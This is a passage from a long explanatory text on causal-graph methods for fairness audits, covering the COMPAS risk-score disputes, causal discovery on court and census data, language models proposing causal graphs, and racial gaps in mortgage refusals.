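| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
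| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

They could check that most ages included someone with no criminal history, but not whether such a person also had the least risky answers about work, education and drugs. They thought this plausible because the items have few possible answers and the least risky ones are fairly common, but they acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

If this assumption is wrong, the age term may not bend at 33. Suppose that age lowered the score by a constant 0.033 a year, but every 20-year-old in the data had at least 0.3 points from the work and education items, perhaps because few people of that age have a steady job. If this minimum fell evenly to zero by 33, the lowest scores would fall by 0.056 a year, as observed. Subtracting the supposed age term would then also remove part of the effect of employment and, if employment differed by race,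 some of the racial gap.

The lowest scores also mix the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because the two ages are equal for the people with those scores. Rudin and colleagues looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none, but they used the same incomplete data.

Another puzzle is that criminal history explained little of the score after Rudin and colleagues removed the effect of age. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, some of them for robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1. They suggest several possible reasons, including errors in their own data, a heavy weight on the missing answers, and mistakes in entering information into COMPAS. If staff had entered the wrong history for this man, adjusting for his true history would not show how COMPAS produced his score.

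### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on behalf of Northpointe. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote them as calling the guide's formula "a clearly informal description" that readers should not take for a technical one. Jackson and Mendoza added that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that the guide includes an equation, and that a program that transforms age before using it would fit their findings. The company's answer makes a bend in the age term more plausible, but it doesn't give the term's shape or confirm the reconstruction.

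Jackson and Mendoza also objected to the test that Rudin and colleagues used to show that they had removed the effect of age. The test compared models with and without age, but both sets of models included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that no effect of age was left. Rudin and colleagues replied only that they could not extract any dependence on age at first arrest.

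The other objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues reworked the general score with arrests and found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Using the wrong records may therefore partly explain why the relationship they had reported was weak. They also conceded that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items.

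The company said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that defendants do not. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, but required any report containing the scores to warn judges that the company had kept the weighting of the factors secret.

### Two graphs of the same score

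ProPublica and its critics relied on different causal graphs, although neither drew one. The table sets out the arrows that their arguments require.

| Arrow | ProPublica | Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Race → score | Present, because race has a weight after adjustment | Not needed to explain the scores |
| Age → score | Constant within each of three bands | A falling line with two bends |
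| Criminal history → score | Through the number of prior offences and the type of charge | Through several scales, in an unknown form |
| Work, education and drug answers → score | Left out | Present but unmeasured |

In both graphs, race is related to age and criminal history. Both sides draw an arrow from age to the score, but they disagree about the form of the equation linking the two. The last row matters at least as much. If Black and white defendants give different answers about work, leaving those answers out can make race appear to affect the score directly, even when the equation for age is correct.

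If race is not an input, the true graph has no direct arrow from race to the score, and ProPublica's coefficient of 0.477 must come from something the regression omitted or described wrongly. The coefficient isn't the total effect of race either, because the regression adjusted for prior offences. These would be a mediator if heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods gave Black defendants longer records.

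ProPublica also adjusted for new arrests in the two years after the score, to compare people of equal risk. This may bias the comparison, because a new arrest may be a collider. Suppose that police arrest Black people more readily, and that unemployment raises both the score and the chance of arrest. Among people with a new arrest, the Black defendants would then tend to have fewer other risk factors, such as unemployment, than the white defendants. Adjusting for arrest would make the racial gap in scores look smaller than it was. ProPublica's regression could understate the effect of race because of this adjustment, while overstating it because of age.

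In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) applied causal estimators to the data that ProPublica had published and concluded that race "actually causes higher risk scores". They argue that this method overcomes the criticisms of earlier work. But ProPublica's data contain none of the work, education or drug items, so no estimator can adjust for them directly. The subscription company's data had the same problem because they didn't include product need. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could still be right if they mean that race affects scores through people's circumstances, but their analysis can't establish that the program itself responds to race.

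### What access to the program would settle

The question in this section's title combines three questions, and opening the program would fully answer only one.

| Question | What access would show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program read race? | The list of inputs, and whether changing race alters the score | Nothing |
| Do its inputs carry effects of race? | How much each answer changes the score | Why the answers differ between groups |
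| Does a new arrest measure crime equally well in both groups? | Nothing | Evidence about crimes that did not lead to arrest |

Access to the COMPAS formula or program would have ended much of the dispute between ProPublica and Rudin and her colleagues. An auditor could have read the age term from the formula, or run the program on the same answers at every age from 18 to 70. The auditor could also have measured how much the work and education items add to each group's average score.

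If those items added 0.2 points more for Black defendants than for white ones, the auditor would know the source of that part of the gap. To call it an effect of race, the auditor would also need a causal graph of schooling, hiring and family income. Rudin and colleagues' conclusion does not rule out such effects, because they ask whether COMPAS depends on race *other than through* age and criminal history. A program that ignores race can still give a Black defendant a higher score because of an arrest that a white defendant would have avoided.

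Publishing the formula would also not explain the courts' decisions. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), a commentary on the reconstruction, points out that such programs inform decisions that people then make. Two judges could see the same score and set different terms for release.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about error rates, but both judged the score against new arrests. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court hearings. A person who committed a burglary but was not arrested therefore counted as not having reoffended.

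Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other, so 30% of the first group and 20% of the second have a new arrest. A program that gives the groups' risks as 30% and 20% matches their arrest rates exactly, but it rates the first group as 1.5 times as risky as the second even though both commit crime at the same rate. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), which includes a reanalysis of COMPAS, makes the general point that a score can be fair as a predictor of arrest but unfair as a predictor of crime.

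The size of this problem depends on the crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police find by looking for them. That evidence may not apply to violent crimes, so the violence score needs a separate check.

Unequal arrest rates also distort comparisons between people with similar records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates how many crimes a group committed by dividing its arrests by the share of its crimes that lead to an arrest. With the invented rates above, 3 arrests would correspond to 5 crimes in the first group and 7.5 in the second. An audit that matches people on arrests would therefore compare people in the first group with people in the second who had committed more crimes. If the program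 gave them equal scores, the audit would find no bias, even though the first group's scores would be too high for the crimes its members had committed.

In ProPublica's results, Black defendants with low scores had new arrests at a rate 32% higher than white defendants with low scores. Among people with high scores, the difference was about 9%. If arrests accurately reflect crime, this would mean that COMPAS underestimated the risk from Black defendants. It could also mean that police were more likely to arrest them for the same conduct. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the Broward data to test whether the time to a new arrest differs by race among people with similar scores, and treats a difference as a sign that something besides the score is involved. The test can't identify the cause without further evidence about policing and people's lives after release.

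In a reanalysis from October 2026, Xiong and Gao (2026, *Technical Report*) used a causal graph whose outcome is the new arrest itself. They drew arrows from race, sex and age to prior offences and the type of charge, and from all five to reoffending within two years. They simulated defendants from this graph, redrew one characteristic at a time while keeping the other random influences fixed, and measured how much the outcome changed. Age accounted for 12.8% of the variation, race for 5.0% and sex for 3.4%, with some overlap. Race's share rose from 3.5% among people under 25 to 10.0% among those over 45.

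These figures do not describe the COMPAS score, which is not in the graph. They also come from a simulation that draws race and age independently, although Rudin and colleagues found that the two are correlated in the real data. Because the outcome is based on arrests, the 5.0% may include differences in policing as well as in conduct.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude from the same weakness in the data that a fairness rule may make a score worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. Critics often argue that such rules make a score less accurate and so put the public at risk, but they measure accuracy against new arrests, which may partly reflect whom the police watch. Whether a rule makes the score worse at predicting crime depends on how many crimes go unrecorded in each group. The study of arrest rates took its estimates from national surveys that ask people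 about crimes they have suffered and drugs they have used. Neither the court records nor the COMPAS program contains this information.

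## Graphs learned from the COMPAS and Adult data

ProPublica and its critics each assumed a causal graph for the COMPAS data. Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from the data instead, but auditors can still dispute which graph is right. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, ran four of these algorithms on the Broward County records. The resulting graphs differed on whether race directly affects reoffending. In one of them, reversing one arrow changed the result from indirect discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour.

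### How an algorithm finds arrows

The best-known algorithm, PC, tests which variables are independent. The Berkeley admissions provide a small example with three variables: sex, department and admission. Suppose men and women had exactly the same admission rate within every department, so the overall gap came entirely from where they applied. PC would take four steps.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
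2. Test each pair for independence, first on its own and then with other variables held fixed, and delete the line between any pair that passes. Here all three pairs are correlated, but sex and admission are independent within departments, so PC deletes the line between those two.
3. Look for colliders. If department were a common effect of sex and admission, those two would be unrelated overall and related within departments. The data show the reverse, so department is not a collider.
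4. Direct any line that would otherwise create a new collider or a loop. There are none in this example.

PC therefore returns "sex — department — admission", with no arrowheads. Three graphs fit this result:

- sex → department → admission
- sex ← department → admission
- sex ← department ← admission

All three graphs imply only one independence, that between sex and admission within departments. They therefore form a Markov equivalence class, and data on more applicants would not help PC choose between them. But the total effect of sex on admission is the whole gap in the first graph and zero in the other two. An auditor can choose the first only by using a fact from outside the data, that applicants have a sex before they choose a department.

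PC also assumes "faithfulness", which means that effects never cancel out exactly. Suppose women applied to departments with more room, which raised their admission rate by five points, while biased committees lowered it by five. Men and women would then have the same overall rate, so PC would delete the line between sex and admission at its first test and never test for a difference within departments. Because it deleted the line without holding department fixed, it would also mark department as a collider and draw an arrow from admission to department. The graph would not show the committees' bias. PC can also delete the line for a weak effect in a small sample, because the test fails to detect it.

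PC's other main assumption is that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. The FCI algorithm drops this assumption. It begins with the same tests, but puts a circle at the end of a line when the tests don't show whether an arrowhead belongs there. As an appendix to *Causal Discovery for Fairness* explains, a line from X to Y with a circle at X and an arrowhead at Y means that X causes Y, or that a hidden variable affects both. FCI's graphs therefore contain fewer false claims, but FCI also gives a direction to fewer lines.

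GES looks for the graph with the best score. It starts with no arrows, keeps adding whichever one improves the score most, and then removes arrows in the same way. The score is

log-likelihood − ½ k log n,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of people. Markov equivalent graphs get the same score, so GES leaves the same kinds of line undirected. Like PC, it assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

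Binkytė and colleagues tested all three algorithms on 100,000 simulated cases from a graph with seven arrows. Each algorithm directed four arrows correctly and left three undirected, and more data would not have helped. Another algorithm, LiNGAM, can direct every arrow if all effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. It recovered the graph when the noise met that condition, but when the noise followed a bell curve, it still directed every arrow and got the graph wrong.

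### Race and reoffending in Broward County

For the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues used race, sex, age, prior convictions and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. They required race, sex and age to come before convictions, and convictions to come before reoffending. The variables don't include the COMPAS score, so what they call discrimination is an effect of race on recorded reoffending and doesn't measure how the program or a judge treated anyone.

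They classed indirect effects through age or sex as "indirect discrimination" and those through prior convictions as "explained". Positive values in the table mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants.

| Algorithm | Direct arrow from race to reoffending | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Yes | −0.064 to 0.096 |
| FCI | Yes | 0 |
| GES | No | −0.018 to 0.084 |
| SBCN | No | 0 |

SBCN, a method designed for fairness audits, draws an arrow from one event to another only if the first comes earlier and makes the second more likely.

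PC and GES may disagree about the direct arrow because their thresholds differ. With about 6,000 people, GES adds an arrow with one parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 4.4. PC requires a rise of about 3.3 at the 1% significance level that Binkytė and colleagues chose. An effect that raises the log-likelihood by an amount between these thresholds would appear in PC's graph but not in GES's. Binkytė and colleagues treat a direct effect as always discriminatory, so the choice of threshold could determine their verdict. The arrow could also represent an effect through work or drug use, which these data omit.

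The total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125. The higher figure is the raw gap in reoffending between the groups, which equals the total effect if nothing confounds race. The lower figure comes from the graph FCI learned, in which age and sex are confounders.

Estimates of indirect discrimination varied more, even among graphs in PC's equivalence class. PC left the edges between race and age and between race and sex undirected, so Binkytė and colleagues tried every combination of directions.

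| Race and age | Race and sex | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Race → age | Race → sex | 0.096 |
| Race → age | Sex → race | −0.018 |
| Age → race | Race → sex | −0.064 |
| Age → race | Sex → race | Ruled out, because race would become a collider |

The rows with 0.096 and −0.064 differ only in the direction of the arrow between race and age. If race affects age, the difference in age between the groups is part of the effect of race. If age affects race, age is a confounder, so the analysis adjusts for it and only the path through sex remains. Binkytė and colleagues call this a form of Simpson's paradox.

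None of these rows makes sense as a description of people. Changing a defendant's race would not change their age or sex, and getting older does not change anyone's race. Race and age are probably correlated in these records because of where families have lived or whom the police arrest. A graph from PC or GES can't represent either explanation, so it has to contain an implausible arrow. FCI allows for hidden common causes, and its figure of 0.050 is the easiest of these to defend because it compares people of the same age and sex.

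Calling prior convictions an "explaining" variable is a value judgement, as is calling choice of department a legitimate mediator in the Berkeley case. Someone who blames policing for Black defendants' longer records could call convictions a "redlining" variable, the paper's term for an illegitimate mediator. The same effect would then count as indirect discrimination, with no change to the data or the graph. Binkytė and colleagues also count a path as explained if it contains at least one explaining variable, so their rule treats an effect that runs through both sex and convictions as legitimate.

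### Incomes in the Adult data

The Adult dataset is the US census data that Frye and colleagues used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI on it in *Causal Humility* (October 2026) and looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income.

PC's graph had a direct arrow from sex to income, as well as indirect paths through marital status, type of employer and working hours. GES's graph also had a direct path from sex to income, but no directed path from race to income. In FCI's graph, only marital status had a path to income on which every arrow had a definite direction. Zanna and colleagues describe a path as visible, absent or unresolved in a given graph, and warn against treating an absent or unresolved path as evidence of no effect. GES's result therefore shows only that this procedure found no path from race to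 income in these variables, not that race has no effect on income.

The earlier study by Binkytė and colleagues also applied PC, FCI and GES to the Adult data, and none of the three algorithms drew a direct arrow from sex to income. The study used only seven variables, including income, and imposed a time order on them. The same algorithm can therefore find a direct effect of sex or miss it depending on which columns the analyst includes. Even with those seven variables, the estimates of indirect discrimination against women under PC and FCI ranged from −0.003 to 0.184. The result again depended partly on an arrow between two variables that don't affect each other, this time sex and age.

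Nobody knows the true graph for the real Adult data, so these studies can't show which algorithm was wrong. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) instead simulated data with the same variables from a graph they had written themselves, adding noise and a hidden confounder. The graph had 28 arrows, including direct ones from sex and race to income. PC recovered 42% of the arrows and GES 58%, but both missed those two. GES's estimate of the total bias was still fairly close to the true figure because its graph contained many false paths. An auditor who saw only that estimate would have had no reason to distrust the graph.

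### Auditing over many graphs

If one graph is unreliable, an auditor could repeat the audit with many. Valério and colleagues, who devised the tax example with Bob, draw random resamples of the data and run a discovery algorithm on each. For every graph in each resulting equivalence class, they fit equations and test the classifier for counterfactual fairness. The "positive switch rate" is the share of people with a prediction of 0 who would have got a 1 with a different protected attribute. They report the average rate over all the graphs and an interval that contains the rates for 95% of them.

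They tested this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used only the two features. The table gives the results for one type, gradient-boosted trees.

| Constraint on the graphs | Number of graphs | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ (correct) | 109 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
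| No arrow from A to X₁ (false) | 209 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

With the correct order, the audit finds that changing A would change most of the negative predictions. When the auditor forbids one true arrow, the audit finds almost no effect, with an even narrower interval. The two intervals don't overlap, and an auditor who saw only one of them would be confident in that result.

This happens because the interval measures how much the estimates vary across the graphs that the constraint allows. Forbidding the arrow removes every graph in which A directly affects X₁. In all the remaining graphs, changing A leaves X₁ unchanged, so their estimates agree but are wrong. Collecting more data would make the interval even narrower. The unconstrained result is less precise but provides a better warning because its interval includes both answers. Its average, 0.210, is about what one would get if a third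 of the graphs gave a rate near 0.6 and the rest gave zero, so it may not match the rate from any of them.

Valério and colleagues also measure how far the graphs disagree about each arrow. If a share p of the graphs contains the arrow, its entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when all the graphs agree and highest when they split evenly. They average this over the arrows and scale it to run from 0 to 1. They suggest that if a plausible constraint lowers the uncertainty, the data support it. Their own test shows otherwise. In the part of the graph made up of A and whatever it affects, the false constraint lowered the entropy from 0.367 to 0.256. It did raise the entropy of the whole graph, from 0.367 to 0.535, but that isn't a reliable warning either. On the Adult data, a sensible order in time raised the entropy of the whole graph from 0.496 to 0.666.

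An auditor could instead check how well the constrained graphs fit the data, a check that Valério and colleagues leave to future work. This would reveal some false constraints, but not one that only reverses an arrow to give a Markov equivalent graph.

Their audit of the COMPAS data has the same problem. They trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending, without race as an input, and put race, age and sex first in the causal order. Changing white defendants to Black switched 28.8% of gradient boosting's predictions of no reoffending, and both ends of the interval were 0.288. But they had forbidden any arrow between race and age, and that arrow had changed the sign of indirect discrimination in PC's graph. Forbidding it is reasonable, because changing someone's race would not make them younger. Still, the narrow interval reflects that decision, and it doesn't account for hidden causes,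 which the method assumes do not exist.

### Bounds instead of averages

An average over graphs gives more weight to an answer that many graphs share, even if none of those graphs is especially plausible. In *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) instead report only the smallest and largest effects across all graphs that fit what the analyst knows. The analyst lists which arrows are certainly present and which are certainly absent.

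Their illustration has four variables, which could stand for a training course, skills, professional contacts and salary. The course improves skills, and both skills and contacts raise salary. The course affects salary only through skills and does not directly affect contacts. Nobody knows whether contacts lead people to the course, or whether contacts affect skills, skills affect contacts, or neither. These unknowns allow six combinations, but one would form a loop, which leaves five graphs.

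Suppose people who took the course earn $6,000 more than others, but only $2,000 more than others with the same contacts. If contacts led people to take the course, they are a confounder and the course's effect is $2,000. If the course improved people's skills and those skills brought them contacts, contacts are a mediator and the effect is $6,000. The bounds on the effect are therefore $2,000 and $6,000, so the course raises earnings under either graph.

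Listing every graph quickly becomes impossible, as ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ of them. Padh and colleagues instead use a numerical optimiser that adjusts the uncertain arrows to search for the smallest and largest estimates of the effect, while penalising loops. In simulations, the range between these estimates contained the true effect at least 97% of the time, but it was typically more than twice as wide as necessary. The optimiser is also not guaranteed to find the most extreme graph.

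They also tried the method on records of 747 low-birth-weight children, some of whom had received specialist home visits. The outcomes were simulated, so the true effect was known to be 4.7. The method gave bounds of 2.4 and 7.2, but the lower bound had a standard deviation of 2.0 across resamples, so it was not clearly above zero.

In this test Padh and colleagues used no expert knowledge. PC's result can depend on column order, so they ran it on ten orders. They treated arrows that appeared in every run as certain and arrows that appeared in none as forbidden. This removes errors that depend on column order. But if PC misses a weak arrow every time, as it could with the direct arrows in the simulated Adult data, the method forbids that arrow and the bounds exclude its effect. The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. The sensitivity analysis for law school grades examined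 such confounders, but with the graph held fixed.

Bounds can still show which conclusions depend on the graph. In the COMPAS results of Binkytė and colleagues, the total effect of race was positive in every graph, while indirect discrimination could be positive or negative depending on the graph. An auditor could report the total effect with a range and give no verdict on indirect discrimination.

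### Fair predictions with a partly known graph

A developer may not need the whole causal graph to build a counterfactually fair predictor. It is enough to know which features the protected attribute doesn't affect and use only those. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), Zuo, Wei and colleagues sort features into three groups, according to whether the attribute affects them in all, some or none of the graphs in the equivalence class. The conservative predictor uses only the last group.

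They also prove that if nothing affects the protected attribute, the uncertain group is empty. The developer can then identify the safe features without directing the remaining lines. They applied this to data on 395 secondary school students, using GES and assuming that nothing affects a student's sex. In the resulting graph, sex affected study time, going out and alcohol consumption. A predictor of maths grades without those features had an average error of 3.51, compared with 3.48 for one that left out only sex.

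Assuming that nothing affects race creates a problem in PC's graph of the COMPAS data, because the undirected lines must then become arrows from race to age and from race to sex. This combination, which gave 0.096, makes age and sex effects of race. Prior convictions are also an effect of race in that graph, so a fair predictor would have no features left and would give every defendant the same prediction. The correlation between race and age probably comes from a hidden cause or from the way people came to be in the data, but Zuo and colleagues assume that neither exists.

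More recent methods relax other requirements. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on counterfactual predictions when only the equivalence class is known, and guards against the worst case within those bounds. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) lets the developer group related variables, such as several medical results, and learns a graph of the groups, which requires far fewer independence tests. The graph may still allow several sets of variables to adjust for, so the training procedure penalises the unfairness measured with whichever set makes the predictor look least fair. Chikahara's method also assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders, so it protects against uncertainty about the direction of arrows but not against the most likely explanation for the line between race and age.

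In *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Cohausz found that discovery algorithms produced more accurate graphs and fairness assessments when they used the background knowledge usually available in fairness cases. The results depend heavily on that knowledge being correct, as the false constraint in the test by Valério and colleagues shows.

### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model can supply background knowledge without any data. The user gives it the names and descriptions of the variables and asks which affect which. In the simulated Adult data, Zanna and Sano found that asking about one pair at a time recovered 81% of the true arrows. But the model proposed 69 arrows, including a false direct arrow from age to income, when the true graph had only 28. An audit based on the proposed graph would have reported direct age discrimination that did not exist.

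Zanna and Sano's own method combines a language model's answers with correlations in the data. It found both true direct arrows, left out the one from age and proposed only 17 arrows in total. However, they tuned its settings and reported the best-performing ones, which they could identify only because they knew the true graph. An auditor would have to choose the settings without knowing the true graph.

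In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for several complete graphs at once, then had it merge and edit them. They used a reference graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. In that graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, and the estimated effect is −0.572.

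| How the model produced the graph | Accuracy of arrows (F₁, where 1 is perfect) | Runs with the wrong verdict on sex |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of variables at a time | 0.586 | 4 of 5 |
| One variable at a time | 0.653 | 3 of 5 |
| Whole graphs, merged and edited | 0.691 | 5 of 5 |

The method with the most accurate graphs never reached the right verdict. In four of its five runs, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. Every initial graph from the model included arrows from sex, but its editing step, which removed weakly justified arrows, often deleted them. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume counts as only one missing arrow out of 19 on the accuracy measure, but it removes the entire effect that a fairness audit is meant to detect.

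GES did reach the right verdict on the same data, but for the wrong reasons. It found nine paths from sex to the test score. The effect along the true path had the wrong sign, and the total effect was negative only because the other paths outweighed it. Newer language models may well do better, but a high score for the whole graph would still not show that they had found the path an auditor needs.

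Tests of these models also have to rule out that they memorised the graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) named several standard test graphs and asked GPT-5-nano to list their arrows. The model reproduced a small medical graph called Asia almost perfectly, but recalled few or none of the arrows in the others. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) concludes from similar tests that existing benchmarks may not measure causal reasoning. *DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that its method relied on memorised graphs, so the problem varies with the model and the graph.

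Writing new graphs avoids this problem but can introduce another. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tests five models on twelve fairness graphs. Ten are hypothetical examples that people drafted with a language model's help, then revised and reviewed. A tested model could match such a graph because it shares the drafting model's assumptions about society, even if those assumptions are false.

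### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors report this uncertainty on a "Causal Card", a six-part document that accompanies a claim about fairness. For the finding of indirect discrimination in PC's graph of the COMPAS data, an auditor might fill it in as follows.

| Part of the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | Race affects reoffending through age or sex |
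| Causal graph or graphs | The equivalence class from PC, with race, sex and age before convictions |
| Assumptions and omissions | No hidden causes; no data on work, drug use or policing; convictions count as a legitimate reason |
| Stability | From −0.064 to 0.096, depending on the arrow between race and age |
| Status of the claim | Unresolved |
| Response | Make no finding either way, and investigate why race and age are related among defendants |

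Each claim can be marked stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The status applies to that claim and not to the whole graph, so the same card system could record the total effect of race as assumption-sensitive. Zanna and colleagues add that an institution can still act when a claim is unresolved. Serious possible harm may justify extra precautions.

The statuses have no numerical thresholds, and they depend on which alternative graphs the auditor considers. In the simulation by Valério and colleagues, an auditor who ruled out the true arrow from A to X₁ could examine 209 graphs, get nearly the same answer from all of them and call the result stable. Auditors are asked to report such constraints on the card, so a reader who knew that A affects X₁ could object. The switch rate and its interval alone would not reveal the problem.

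## Mortgage refusals: which differences between applicants to adjust for

In August 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, reported that mortgage lenders refused Black applicants far more often than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders' associations replied that the analysis had left out credit scores. There is little disagreement about the direction of the arrows in this case, unlike in the graphs learned from court records. A low score makes refusal more likely, and Black applicants have lower scores on average. The open questions are how much of the gap the scores explain and whether an audit should adjust for them.

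### The Markup's regression

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most American lenders report their mortgage applications to the government, which publishes much of the data. In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, Martinez (2021) describes how The Markup started with more than 17 million applications from 2019 and kept about 2.4 million. These were for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, to buy a home the applicant would live in, and each had ended in a loan or a refusal.

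Lenders had dismissed an earlier investigation because it lacked the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). The government began publishing both in 2019. The Markup used them in a logistic regression whose 17 variables also included race, income and loan size.

| Group | Odds of refusal, relative to similar white applicants |
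|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 |
| Native American | 1.7 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 |
| Latino | 1.4 |

Martinez describes these figures as "times as likely", but they are ratios of odds. If lenders refuse 8% of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means they refuse 13.5% of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times as many. The wording matters more for large ratios. The Markup reported that applicants with the heaviest debts were nearly 46 times as likely to be refused as those with the lightest. That can't be literally true if lenders refuse more than about 2% of the applicants with the lightest debts.

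Two choices in the regression could bias the estimated racial gap in opposite directions. The Markup sorted debt-to-income ratios into four bands, so it treated everyone from 43% to 49% alike. If Black applicants tended to be near the top of a band, the regression would attribute some of the effect of debt to race, as could happen with the age bands in ProPublica's regression. The Markup also adjusted for the share of white residents in the neighbourhood. If lenders avoid Black neighbourhoods (redlining), this adjustment hides part of the effect of race on refusals.

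### The missing credit scores

The American Bankers Association told The Markup that credit history can help explain why "seemingly comparable applicants" get different decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association agreed, and said that regulators consider refusal gaps in these data insufficient for judging whether lending is fair. Omitting credit history could matter a great deal, because in 2019 the median credit score of white applicants was nearly 60 points higher than that of Black applicants. For standard conventional loans, the gap was about 35 points.

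The Markup answered that lenders report the scores to the government, which withholds them from the public for privacy reasons. The Markup's *Dozens of Mortgage Lenders Showed Significant Disparities. Here Are the Worst* (2021) adds that regulators who had the scores still found disparities after accounting for them. This shows that the scores don't explain the whole gap, but they could explain most of it.

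The mortgage bankers also objected that The Markup had left out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which suit people with low credit scores and small deposits. Black applicants got almost 65% of the FHA loans they applied for and 61% of the conventional ones, while white applicants got about 75% of each.

### The program's recommendation and the lender's decision

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the confidential data to analyse nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including those for FHA loans and refinancing. The data contained credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the programs lenders use to assess applications for government-backed loans.

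The program recommends whether to approve the loan, and an underwriter at the lender then makes the decision. The underwriter may accept someone the program did not, or refuse someone it accepted, perhaps because the lender has stricter requirements or can't verify the applicant's income. Applicants may not know whether the program or the underwriter stopped them. WCCB Charlotte's *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, a reprint of The Markup's main story, quotes a woman whose loan fell through two days before signing as saying, "It seemed like it was getting rejected by an algorithm."

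Bhutta and colleagues separate the two stages with a pair of equations:

program's recommendation = g(X, u)

lender's decision = h(X*, u, w, r) + e.

X stands for the risk factors in the data, such as credit score, and u for risk factors that the program receives but the data omit, such as savings. X* is X after the lender has checked it, w is anything else the lender considers, r is race and e is human error. The program is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, so r does not appear in the first equation. Any racial gap in the program's recommendations must therefore come through X or u.

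The program did not recommend 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white ones, while lenders refused 18% and 8%. If lenders had followed the program exactly, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. The table shows how much adjustment narrows the gap in lenders' decisions, in percentage points relative to white applicants.

| Adjusted for | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
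| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| The program's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, place and date | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The full set of adjustments explains more than three quarters of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants, leaving 2 percentage points. With a white refusal rate of 8%, that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, well below The Markup's 1.8, though the two studies cover different loans. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s found a remaining gap of about 8 points.

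### What the last two points could be

The same adjustments left a gap of 1.5 points between Black and white applicants in the program's recommendations. Since race is not an input to the program, Bhutta and colleagues infer that Black applicants had more risk factors that are missing from the data. These factors could also explain some of the lenders' refusals.

They tested this on the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with comparable records, then compared strictness with the unexplained racial gap. For Black applicants, the gap averaged 0.7 points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 among the strictest third. They suggest that strict lenders require more of something the data omit, such as savings, and that fewer minority applicants can meet the requirement.

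Biased underwriters could produce the same pattern, however, because staff have more chances to discriminate at a strict lender than at one that rarely refuses applicants with good records. Hidden risk also does not easily explain the result for Asian applicants. Their gap had the strongest correlation with strictness, 0.65, yet the program found almost no hidden difference between them and white applicants. A hidden factor could explain their gap only if lenders consider it and the program does not.

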